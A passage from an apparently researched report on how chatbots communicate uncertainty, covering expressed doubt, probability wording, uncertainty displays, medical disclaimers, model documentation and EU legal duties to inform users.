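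Expressed doubt probably improved accuracy partly by leading people to consult other sources. When a response began with first-person doubt, the share of participants who reported searching the web rose from 23% to 34%. This may be why accuracy rose here but not in the multiple-choice experiments.

Participants also had to guess why the system expressed doubt. Of the 186 who saw it do so, 102 thought it couldn't answer the question, for instance because it had found conflicting sources. A few suspected that it was avoiding liability or trying to seem thoughtful, and a user who believes either of these has little reason to check the answer.

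### What "likely" means to different people

Small changes in wording can alter how much people rely on an answer. In the trivia task that Zhou and colleagues used, 52% of people relied on an answer introduced with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 84% with "I'm pretty confident it's". Only 4% relied on one introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's". Every percentage in their list is a multiple of four, so probably only about 25 people judged each phrase, and the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be four people. In the medical experiment, by contrast, people still agreed with 73% of the responses that began with first-person doubt. Some would have reached the same answer alone, but a detailed and fluent response after "I'm not sure" may also restore much of the trust that people lost at the opening.

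Research on climate reports shows that people interpret terms such as "likely" differently. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, gives each term an official meaning. "Very likely" means a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 people to read sentences based on the 2007 report and estimate the probability the report's writers had in mind.

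Participants' readings of the probability terms varied widely and were too close to the middle of the scale. When the text gave no numbers, the median reading was 86% for "very likely" and 33% for "very unlikely", and a quarter of participants put "very likely" below 70%. Nearly two thirds reversed the order of at least two terms. Three of the six sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contained a double negative, which may have confused some people, though the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

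Each person was fairly consistent from one sentence to the next, so people mostly disagreed with each other rather than with themselves. Budescu and colleagues call the result an "illusion of communication", because speakers and readers assume everyone else uses the words as they do. A user who reads "likely" as 55% and one who reads it as 85% won't learn from the chatbot that they disagree.

Letting some participants open a table of the official meanings at any time helped only slightly. Printing the range beside each term worked better, and reduced the share of estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, a later study in 24 countries found a similar benefit. The share of correct readings rose from 27% to 40%, but most readers missed the intended meaning even with the numbers.

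The meaning of a probability word also depends on the subject. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews experiments in which people read the same word as a higher probability when the event was common or its consequences were severe. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one took "triggering is likely" to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. A 10% chance of an avalanche is high for anyone standing on the slope. For the same reason, people could read "a reaction is likely" quite differently in answers about a mild rash and a fatal drug interaction.

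Official scales don't agree on what probability words mean either. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists "likely" as 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority and 60–90% for NATO, while the IPCC's range extends to 100%. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that US intelligence guidelines set "very unlikely" at 5–20%, a much wider band than the IPCC's. A chatbot company that wanted to define its probability words would have no common standard to adopt.

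Two phrases can express the same probability and leave different impressions. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues ran eight experiments with 4,150 people for *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* and found that "unlikely" suggested less agreement among scientists than positive terms such as "a small probability". The University of Essex's *Public trust in science undermined by IPCC risk language* (2025) explains that positive wording draws attention to why the event might happen. "It's unlikely to be serious" and "there's a small chance it's serious" could therefore lead two patients with the same symptom to act differently.

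Language models and people also interpret expressions of probability differently. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) asked 19 models what probability they assigned to 11 expressions and compared the replies with averages from 20 studies of people. The models generally gave higher probabilities than people do, and varied most on "possible". If a model uses words the way it interprets them, it will write "likely" for a higher probability than its readers will infer. That would happen to partly offset the overconfidence described in the previous section. However, the study tested how models interpret the words, and models may use them differently when they write.

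Comparing a model with an average person also hides how much people disagree. In one study, the middle half of people's values for "likely" ran from 55% to 85%, so a quarter gave 55% or less and another quarter gave 85% or more. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), which builds a similar human benchmark, uses the midpoint of that range, 70%, as the study's value. A model could match the average exactly and still mislead many of its users.

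### Words, numbers and highlighting

A number avoids the ambiguity of a word like "likely", but it can look more exact than the estimate behind it. Words are more familiar, and *U-Lens* (2026) notes that they suit chatbots because people already use language to seek and interpret information there. Highlighting can mark the doubtful part of a long answer, which a single phrase or percentage can't do.

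Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared numerical and highlighted displays in an experiment modelled on the medical one by Kim and colleagues. They showed 192 people GPT-4o mini's responses to eight medical questions, half of them wrong. Participants could follow links in the response or search the web. One group of 48 saw no uncertainty, and the other three groups of 48 saw it in different forms:

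- **Whole answer:** a bar with one percentage, which the model had stated itself.
- **Relations:** a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage.
- **Tokens:** red shading behind individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability.

Confidence in the table is participants' confidence in their own final answers, on a five-point scale.

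| Display | Agreed with model | Confidence, model right | Confidence, model wrong | Difference | Answered correctly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 67.4% | 4.48 | 4.08 | 0.40 | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.41 | 61.7% |
| Relations | 66.9% | 4.05 | 3.81 | 0.24 | 64.6% |
| Tokens | 73.0% | 4.36 | 3.98 | 0.38 | 64.8% |

The whole-answer and relation displays lowered people's confidence in their own answers. The token display didn't significantly lower it, but did increase agreement with the model. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, or how much more confident people were when the model was right than when it was wrong.

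The whole-answer bar lowered users' confidence by almost the same amount when the model was right (0.19 points) as when it was wrong (0.20). Like the general warning in the first section, it could improve calibration but not discrimination. With the relation diagram, confidence fell somewhat more when the model was right, although that difference could be due to chance.

The diagram also discouraged checking. Participants who saw it clicked on links in 32% of trials, compared with 56% without any display, and searched the web in 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram itself as a check. That is plausible, and it is worrying because the percentages in the diagram came from the same model as the answer. Their claim that the diagram increased confidence in the model is less well supported. Confidence was lowest with the diagram in their main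 analysis, but it was highest in a later one.

The red shading may have increased agreement because it made the unshaded words look verified. But a sentence made of probable words can still be false, like the one about chocolate milk and brown cows. Some participants found the shading useful for deciding what to check, and others found it distracting.

The experiment can't show that the level of detail caused these differences, because the three displays also differed in how the researchers estimated the uncertainty and how they drew it. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this as realistic, since different levels of detail require different methods. But they therefore compared three designs, not just three levels of detail, and a percentage beside a plain list of arguments might not discourage checking. The researchers also left the model's estimates uncorrected, including its overconfidence.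 A better estimate in the same bar might have helped.

None of these experiments compares words, numbers and highlighting using the same estimates, so they don't establish which form is best. The climate research supports pairing a word with a number. The results from Steyvers and colleagues suggest that even three plain phrases can help users tell correct answers from incorrect ones if the phrases are based on a reasonably good estimate.

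### When doubt costs more than it saves

Doubt makes people reject some right answers as well as some wrong ones. Let $L$ be the loss of accuracy when doubt accompanies a right answer, $G$ the gain when it accompanies a wrong one, and $p$ the chance that a doubted answer is right. The earlier formula for the effect of explanations applies here with the signs reversed, so doubt raises average accuracy only if

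$$p < \frac{G}{G+L}$$

In the medical experiment, first-person doubt lowered users' accuracy by 3.0 points when the model's answer was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the answer was wrong, so it would help overall only if fewer than 74% of the doubted answers were right. Impersonal doubt lowered accuracy by 11.7 points on right answers and raised it by 15.2 on wrong ones, which reduces the threshold to 57%. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time would therefore reduce its users' accuracy by adding doubt at random.

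Real models can do better than random, but not by much. Yona and colleagues report that on realistic factual questions, models' confidence typically has a discrimination of 0.70 to 0.85. Suppose a chatbot gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and expresses doubt about 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, which corresponds to a discrimination of 0.70. It would doubt 240 answers, and 180 of them, or 75%, would be right. First-person doubt would leave accuracy on those answers almost unchanged, and impersonal doubt would lower it by about 5 points.

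If the chatbot instead doubted 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, for a discrimination of 0.85, only 53% of the doubted answers would be right. Both wordings would then help, by 2.4 and 1.0 points. Whether expressing doubt helps can therefore depend on how good the chatbot's estimate is. This calculation is rough because it uses people's reactions from an experiment in which doubt was unrelated to whether the answer was right, and users who found it reliable might respond more strongly. It also treats rejecting a right answer as equal to accepting a wrong one, but someone asking about a drug interaction might be willing to double-check several right answers to catch one wrong one.

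First-person expressions of doubt made people less willing to use the system, which gives companies their own reason to worry about them. One participant found the system too noncommittal to trust. But it hedged a random half of its responses, which is a good reason to trust it less. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment by Radensky and others with a music recommender, in which accurate signals of confidence increased trust the most without encouraging overreliance. Users may lose trust mainly when they can't use the doubt a system expresses.

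People who see "I'm not sure" every day may stop noticing it, but this habituation is harder to assess from short studies. Kim and colleagues and Villavicencio and colleagues each tested eight questions in a single session, and Steyvers and colleagues tested 40. In the example with a discrimination of 0.70, a user who checked every doubted answer would find nothing wrong three times out of four. The user might understandably stop checking, and reminders to pay attention wouldn't solve the problem. To learn how quickly habituation develops, researchers would have to follow people for weeks as they used a chatbot whose doubt had a known accuracy.

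Stated confidence can also do harm when it is wrong. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical participant whose confidence ratings perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones, but who still gives 99% to every wrong answer. If a chatbot did this, a researcher could use the ratings to tell which answers were right, but a user who took 99% at face value would accept every mistake. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's forecasts about open conjectures were overconfident in the same way, though less so.

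If a chatbot sometimes expresses doubt, users may take an answer without any as a sign that it is sure. The medical experiment found little evidence of this. When the system was wrong and expressed no doubt, people in the impersonal group were right 32.8% of the time, almost the same as the 33.0% in the group that never saw doubt. But they saw only a few questions, and regular users would have much longer to form that expectation. Kim and colleagues also warn that someone spreading false information could make it more persuasive by having a model add a little doubt.

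## General warnings, model documents and the legal duty to inform

Doubt about a particular answer can at least direct a reader to that answer. A notice under every answer cannot, and a little probability explains why. If $W$ stands for the warning, then

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong}\mid W)}{P(\text{right}\mid W)} = \frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})} \times \frac{P(W\mid \text{wrong})}{P(W\mid \text{right})}$$

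The left side is the odds that an answer is wrong, given the warning. The first fraction on the right is the odds before the warning is considered. The last fraction is the probability that the warning appears with a wrong answer, divided by the probability that it appears with a right one. A permanent notice appears with every answer, so both probabilities are 1 and the odds stay the same. In the previous section's example, a chatbot expressed doubt about 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. The last fraction is then 3, so an expression of doubt triples the odds that the answer is wrong.

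A permanent notice can still lower users' trust in all the answers, which makes sense for those who had assumed that chatbots are never wrong. But "can make mistakes" applies equally to a model that errs once in ten answers and one that errs once in a thousand, so users have to guess how much less to trust the answers.

Warnings could also help indirectly, by prompting users to check. In the previous section's medical experiment, even random first-person doubt improved users' accuracy, probably in part because more of them searched the web. A notice might lead to the same kind of search, which would find the mistake. But users would first have to notice the warning, and they may well overlook a line of small print that never changes.

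### Replacing one line with a set of cards

ChatGPT and Gemini both show a short notice at the bottom of the chat screen. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) treated the quoted phrase as typical of such notices and tested whether a fuller explanation of the risks would better serve people looking for health information.

The final sample was 500 American adults. One group of 116 saw only the generic notice, under five scripted health conversations with a chatbot. The other 384 first went through cards that each described one risk, gave an example conversation and explained what was wrong with the chatbot's reply. In one example, a user mentions a "partner" and plans for a family, and the reply assumes that the partner is a husband. After five seconds, questions appeared on each card about how important the risk was and whether the participant had known about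 it.

The cards came in four versions. Two presented general risks of language models and two presented risks specific to health, though all the examples concerned health. Two of the four also began with cards on how the models work, for instance that they generate text by probability and that a claim is hard to trace to its source.

| Average rating (1–5) | Generic notice | Risk cards |
|---|---:|---:|
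| Trust in chatbots for health information | 3.13 | 2.73 |
| Confidence in deciding when to use them | 3.97 | 3.85 |

The cards lowered trust by 0.40 points. The standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals differ, was about 0.9. Zhou and colleagues report a moderate effect of $d = -0.45$, where Cohen's $d$ is the difference divided by the standard deviation. Confidence in deciding when to use a chatbot fell slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance, although they had predicted a rise.

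Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones ($d = -0.26$). Explaining how the models work had a slightly smaller effect on trust ($d = -0.21$), which narrowly missed statistical significance. It did not increase people's confidence in their decisions. Knowing that a model generates text by probability doesn't help people decide whether to ask it a particular health question.

The experiment shows less about the generic notice than its title suggests. Everyone in the comparison group saw the notice, and every group saw the notice, the cards or both, so the results can't show whether "AI can make mistakes" has any effect. The cards also got far more attention than a notice does. Participants read them one at a time and rated each one shortly before rating their trust, so that attention may have contributed as much to the drop in trust as the content did. A company can't assume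 that the same text would have the same effect on a help page.

### Who gained confidence

Before the experiment, participants answered two factual questions about language models, which gave each an AI literacy score of 0, 1 or 2. Among people who saw only the generic notice, those with the lowest scores trusted chatbots most and were most confident that they could tell when to use one.

The cards affected people differently depending on this score. If $L$ is a person's score, the paper's results imply that the effect of the cards was roughly

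$$\text{change in confidence} \approx -0.12 + 0.42\,(L - 1.08)$$

$$\text{change in trust} \approx -0.40 + 0.31\,(L - 1.08)$$

Here 1.08 is the average score, the first number in each line is the average difference between the groups, and the multiplier is the paper's estimate of how much the effect changes with each extra correct answer.

| Literacy score | Change in trust | Change in confidence |
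|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | −0.73 | −0.57 |
| 1 | −0.42 | −0.15 |
| 2 | −0.11 | +0.27 |

These estimates are approximate because they assume that each correct answer makes the same difference. They suggest that the cards made the best-informed participants more confident about when to use a chatbot but barely changed their trust. Participants who got both questions wrong lost a good deal of confidence and trust.

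Zhou and colleagues tested for several such differences without having predicted them, and the more comparisons researchers make, the more likely some are to look significant by chance. The paper reports 15 tests in one place and 10 in another. The result for confidence ($p = 0.001$) remains significant after a strict correction for either number, but the result for trust ($p = 0.033$) doesn't, and neither does the finding that people who enjoy analytical thinking less lost confidence after reading the cards ($p = 0.019$).

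Zhou and colleagues regard the larger drop in trust among less knowledgeable people as a correction, because it brought their views closer to those of better-informed people. This assumes that the better-informed participants trusted chatbots about the right amount, which is plausible but untested. The failure to raise confidence isn't clearly bad. Participants who saw only the notice already rated their confidence at nearly 4 out of 5 on average, and people who can't tell when to rely on a chatbot shouldn't feel sure that they can. But losing that certainty without getting any guidance would be a problem, and the written comments suggest that this happened to many participants.

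People commonly responded to the cards by resolving to be careful and verify important information, but they rarely wrote what they would verify or how. Some found reasons to think the warnings didn't apply to them. One wrote that the examples were much worse than anything they had seen from a chatbot, and another attributed the difference to paying $20 a month for ChatGPT. A few misunderstood the cards. One thought an example about privacy showed that an AI could retrieve a real person's medical records.

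Research on other hazards gives a reason to expect that warnings about chatbots will lead to vague resolutions. Zhou and colleagues cite a review of 127 papers that found frightening messages work better when they also explain how to respond. The obvious response to a warning about smoking is to stop, but a warning about chatbots has no such obvious response, because the same person may sensibly use a chatbot to understand a medical term and unwisely use it to change a dose.

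### Differences between tasks

Participants also rated how comfortable they would be using a chatbot and a traditional search engine for each of five health tasks. The table shows how much the cards reduced their preference for the chatbot.

| Task | Effect of cards ($d$) | $p$ |
|---|---:|---:|
| Help with an impairment or condition | −0.30 | 0.008 |
| Medical questions | −0.29 | 0.006 |
| Therapeutic mental health support | −0.25 | 0.055 |
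| Healthy lifestyle advice | −0.11 | 0.441 |
| Emotional companionship | −0.07 | 0.596 |

Zhou and colleagues count only the top two effects as significant, but the effect for mental health support is nearly as large, so the results don't show that the cards worked for arthritis and not for depression. Companionship was the only task for which every group preferred the chatbot to search, and the cards made almost no difference there. Zhou and colleagues suggest that lonely people value a quick reply that doesn't judge them, and that these qualities are easier to notice than the risks. Search is also an odd comparison for this task, because a list of web pages offers little companionship.

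Participants read scripted conversations and never had to accept or reject an answer, so the experiment did not measure actual reliance. Those who trusted chatbots less might have rejected more wrong answers, more right ones, or both, or they might have gone on using chatbots as before. Zhou and colleagues cite other research in which persistent disclaimers reduced overreliance, though the effects varied between tasks and users. A test of a warning also has to count the right answers that people reject, for the reason given in the first section.

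### Disclaimers in medical answers

Chatbots can also put a disclaimer in the answer itself, such as "I am an AI and not qualified to give medical advice." Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, measured how often they do. In early 2025 they tested models released since 2022 on 500 medical questions based on what patients search for online. They asked each question three times and counted the answers in which the model disclaimed medical expertise.

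| Year of release | Models tested | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

Sharma and colleagues estimate this decline at 8.1 percentage points a year, but they fitted the trend to only four yearly averages, and the first comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The 2024 average depends almost entirely on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers. The other eight models from that year must have averaged only about 1.3%, so most developers' models had nearly stopped including disclaimers by then.

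Sharma and colleagues also asked models to interpret 1,500 medical images, and report that the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure seems to be wrong. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four models from that year, included a disclaimer for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. The paper's own figures for all four models average about 10%, so the 1.05% may be a misplaced decimal point. An average of 10% would still be a decline from 2023, but a much smaller one than the paper reports.

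The study didn't count advice to see a doctor, because such advice doesn't state the model's own limits. This definition is reasonable, but it excludes the advice that may help patients most, such as "ask your pharmacist before combining these", which gives them something to do. A model that replaced "I am not a doctor" with such advice would have scored zero. The researchers used the companies' APIs, so they didn't see any notices the apps display. All the models they tested have newer successors, which may behave differently.

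How much users lost depends on what they could learn from the disclaimers. The frequency of disclaimers varied with the subject. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions, where a mistake can do serious harm. Models that diagnosed images more accurately included fewer disclaimers. But users would need a model to include them more often when it was wrong, and this comparison between models doesn't show that any did.

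Disclaimers on images varied with the stakes. GPT-4 Turbo included one in 34% of its answers about mammograms, but in 52% for scans in the category most suggestive of cancer. Such a disclaimer appears more often where an error would do the most harm, which is a good reason to check the answer, though it doesn't mean the answer is more likely to be wrong. Sharma and colleagues recommend a disclaimer on every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is. Adapting it is the better part of this idea, because a fixed sentence on every answer would only repeat the notice at the bottom of the screen at greater length.

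### Model cards and system cards

Developers publish documents about their models that include some of what the notices leave out. A model card describes a model's intended uses, test results and known limits. A system card usually also covers the safeguards around the model in a finished product.

Many model cards are incomplete. Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which only 17.4% of the model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, had anything in the section on bias, risks and limitations. Anyone can upload a model there, so the figure doesn't describe the documents that large companies publish about the best-known chatbots.

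The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a better guide to those companies. It scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models and practices. The first edition, in 2023, covered ten developers, and their average score was 37. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) covered fourteen developers, reported improvement in every area and attributed this partly to the index. But according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average fell from 58 to 40. The average can change when different companies are included, so these figures don't show how much any one company changed. They do cast doubt on whether publishing scores is enough to keep companies open.

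According to the 2025 index, companies tend to disclose their models' results in tests of capabilities and risks. They disclose much less about how they ran the tests, whether outsiders took part, and how far the test questions overlapped with the training data. A model that saw the questions in training can score well without being able to answer new ones. Lay readers can therefore often find the score, which they are most likely to look for, but not the information they need to judge it. The index scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and all five ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that big companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one.

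The index measures disclosure, so a company could score 100 with documents that none of its customers understand. Customers aren't the main audience for such documents. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models deals with documentation for regulators and for companies that build on those models. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra is useful to these readers and to researchers, but its finding that Astra's traces are harder to monitor doesn't help a customer with a question about a lease decide what to do differently.

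The risk-card experiment also gives some idea of how well lay people would understand such documents. Zhou and colleagues took the risk descriptions from lists that experts had compiled for researchers, developers and regulators, and deliberately kept the original wording. They acknowledge that some of it may be hard for people without a technical background, and this may have contributed to the misunderstandings. Participants were also paid to read short cards one by one. If chatbot users treat long technical reports anything like the online privacy notices that Larsson and colleagues discuss, few would open one voluntarily. A company could easily find out how many do and what they learn by counting visits and then testing readers.

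Even a clear document can't mark the wrong answer on a user's screen, but it could do more than a general notice if it gave separate error rates for different kinds of question. Suppose a chatbot gets 90% of general health questions right and 60% of questions about drug interactions, and a user asks equal numbers of both. A user who knows only that the chatbot is right 75% of the time can do no better than 75% confidence in every answer, which gives a Brier score of 0.188 and no discrimination. One who knows both rates can be 90% confident in one kind of answer and 60% in the other. Their Brier score improves to

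$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9 \times 0.1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.6 \times 0.4) = 0.165$$

and they are on average 12 points more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. These rates are invented, and real ones would depend on how people phrase their questions. But a sentence such as "four in ten answers about drug interactions are wrong" would be short enough to display beside the answer, where a user might actually see it.

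### The right to an explanation a person can understand

European law has addressed the difference between displaying a procedure and making it understood. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on Case C-203/22, describes how an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated the customer's credit too low. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, the customer had a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet hadn't provided it, and another court then asked the Court of Justice what the company had to do in practice.

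According to the Swiss banking-law centre CDBF, the Administrative Court of Vienna took the view that the customer should receive at least the data used and the formula behind the score. In February 2025 the EU court ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficient explanation by itself, because neither is concise and intelligible enough for the person concerned.

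The company must instead describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their personal data it used and how. The Court of Justice of the European Union suggested that it could be appropriate to explain how far different data would have changed the result. For instance, Dun & Bradstreet might tell a customer that the same application would have succeeded with one fewer unpaid bill. The customer could then spot a bill they had in fact paid and challenge the decision, without needing to see a formula.

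In the terms of the first section, the court found procedural transparency insufficient and required semantic transparency. It also required faithfulness, since the explanation has to describe what the company "actually applied". An explanation that a language model writes after a decision could easily be understandable without being faithful. If a lender used a language model to assess applicants, neither the full trace nor a summary of it would be a safe way to comply. The trace could be too long to understand, and both could omit what caused the decision.

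The court's suggestion about different data is more promising for language models, because a company can follow it without knowing how the model works. It can change one fact in an application, run the model again and see whether the decision changes. Because a model's answers may vary between runs, the company would have to run each version several times and report how often the result changed. This method resembles the tests with planted hints, except that its purpose is to inform the applicant.

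A company can't withhold information simply by calling it a trade secret. It must give the disputed material to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. National law can't impose a general bar on access to trade secrets.

The ruling concerns automated decisions that an organization makes about a person from their personal data. It gives no similar right to someone who asks a chatbot whether a landlord can keep a deposit, because the chatbot gives advice and nobody makes a decision about them.

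### Who must be told what under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers a wider range of situations, but most of its duties to inform are narrower than they sound. It distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, from deployers, which use them professionally. If a bank uses a company's software to assess loan applicants, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Someone who uses a chatbot privately at home is neither a provider nor a deployer.

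The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, in areas such as employment, education, essential services and justice, and safety-related systems in products covered by Annex I. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and adopted in July 2026, postponed many of them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The table shows the position in December 2026.

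| Duty | Who informs whom | What about | Does it apply now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50(1) | Provider informs people who interact with the system | That it is AI, unless this is obvious | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |
| Article 50(2) | Provider marks output so that software can detect it | That AI generated or altered the content | Yes, since 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market before August |
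| Article 50(4) | Deployer informs the audience | Deepfakes, and AI text on public matters that no human has reviewed | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |
| Article 13 | Provider of a high-risk system informs the deployer | Accuracy, limitations and how to interpret output | No, starts 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| Article 26(11) | Deployer of a high-risk system listed in Annex III informs people affected by its decisions | That it uses the system | No, starts 2 December 2027 |
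| Article 86 | Deployer explains a decision to the person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Formally yes, but see below |

Article 50(1) is the only one of these duties that regularly concerns chatbot users. The European Commission (2026) explains in its guidelines that telling people they are dealing with AI should help them avoid overreliance and calibrate their trust. The notice must come at the start of the first interaction. An AI agent that contacts people for someone else, for example to make a booking, must also disclose whom it is acting for.

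This duty is worth having, since a person who mistakes a chatbot for a human adviser may misjudge it badly. But it can't do much to help people judge how reliable an answer is. The notice "You are talking to an AI" applies equally to every answer from the same chatbot and gives no error rate. It is even less informative than "AI can make mistakes", which the Act doesn't require. People who open ChatGPT or Claude already know they are using an AI, and the provider needn't tell them if that is obvious to a reasonably observant person. The European Commission wants providers to interpret this exception narrowly.

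The duty also applies only when the AI communicates with people directly. If a customer service employee reads an AI tool's suggestion and passes it on, the provider doesn't have to ensure that the customer knows it came from an AI. The advice may be just as wrong as a chatbot's, and the customer may find it more convincing because it comes from a person.

The European Commission's *Article 13* comes much closer to covering what a person would need to judge an output. The instructions for a high-risk system must include its expected accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce it and, where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups of people. This information must be "relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers". A bank using such a system to assess loans would therefore have to receive instructions it can understand, but the article gives loan applicants no right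 to see them. It also doesn't cover an ordinary chatbot that isn't part of a high-risk system.

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives the person affected by a decision the right to obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions based on the output of most Annex III systems, if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision doesn't have to be fully automatic, so the right could help someone whose application a bank employee rejected after consulting an AI system. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it, as the GDPR does for some automated decisions.

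It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Digital Omnibus did not postpone the article, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply to Annex III systems until December 2027. On the most natural reading, the right has little practical effect until then, though a court could disagree. For now, someone who wants to challenge an automated decision has a firmer basis in the GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling.

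Enforcement of the duties that do apply may also be uneven. Breaching Article 50 can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. National authorities are mainly responsible for enforcing the article, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reported in the summer of 2026 that several EU countries had not yet appointed theirs.

The Omnibus also weakened the Act's provision on AI literacy. Organizations previously had to do their best to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI literate. They now have to support the development of AI literacy, and the European Parliament and Council added that they needn't guarantee any particular level. Neither version requires companies to teach their customers. If warnings help mainly people who already know something about language models, as the experiment with risk cards suggests, many of the people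 who most need that knowledge will have to get it elsewhere.

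## Displays that make answers easier to check

Even when users can't tell from a warning which answers are wrong, they can still check the answers. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. For a single decision, it matters much less whether the explanation faithfully describes the model's reasoning.

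Fok and Weld's main example is a maze in which a person has to decide whether any route leads to the exit. If the software only answers "yes", the person must either trust it or solve the maze. If the software also draws a route, the person can check whether it crosses a wall, regardless of how the software found it. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, which can take exponentially long to solve but whose solutions are quick to check.

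The same display can fail when the question changes. A drawn route that crosses a wall shows that this route is wrong, but another may exist. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, Fok and Weld expect a route to the recommended exit to help very little. People would need to see the shortest route to each exit and compare them.

Highlighting text in a source helps users check an answer only if the highlighted part contains enough evidence to confirm it. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source that names Ulm is enough. But highlighted praise from the opening lines of a film review doesn't confirm that the review is positive, because it may end by calling the film terrible.

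Fok and Weld reviewed experiments on 29 decision tasks and noted where people with AI advice did better than either the people or the AI alone. This happened in all five tasks where the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. It happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened without the explanation, when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence. However, the results were already public when Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification, which could have influenced their judgments.

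### When checking is worth the effort

People may not check an answer even when they can. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that they weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. They describe this trade-off in words, but a simple inequality captures the idea. If $p$ is the chance that the answer is wrong, $L$ is the loss from acting on a wrong answer and $c$ is the cost of checking, then checking pays when

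$$pL > c$$

Suppose an answer has a 10% chance of being wrong and the user would lose 50, in money or minutes, from a mistake. The expected loss is 5. If checking takes 3 and always finds the mistake, it saves the user 2 on average. If checking takes 8, it leaves them 3 worse off on average, so they do better to accept the answer and the occasional mistake. A check that takes 8 is worthwhile only if the chance of error is above 16%.

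Users decide whether to check an answer based on how often they think the chatbot is wrong, and their estimate may be far too low. Suppose accepting a wrong answer causes a loss of 50. Someone who thinks the chatbot is wrong only 2% of the time expects a loss of 1, so they won't check even at a cost of 3. Expressed doubt can help users see which answers to check. In the earlier example of a chatbot with a discrimination of 0.70, 25% of the doubted answers were wrong, compared with about 5% of the others, so the expected losses are 12.5 and 2.6. It is therefore worth checking the doubted answers even at a cost of 8, and accepting the others even if checking costs only 3.

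Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Highlighting its route made no detectable difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest ones, which took the most effort to solve alone. Written directions ("left, up, right") worked no better than showing the suggestion alone. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer paid 50 cents than when it paid one cent.

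In the most obvious display, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer. But software that can detect the crossing could withhold the route instead. Every wrong suggestion in these experiments came with a route that visibly broke the rules, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer may come with reasoning that contains no visible mistake. A chatbot's reasoning is also more like the written directions, which didn't help, than like a highlighted line.

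### Links to sources

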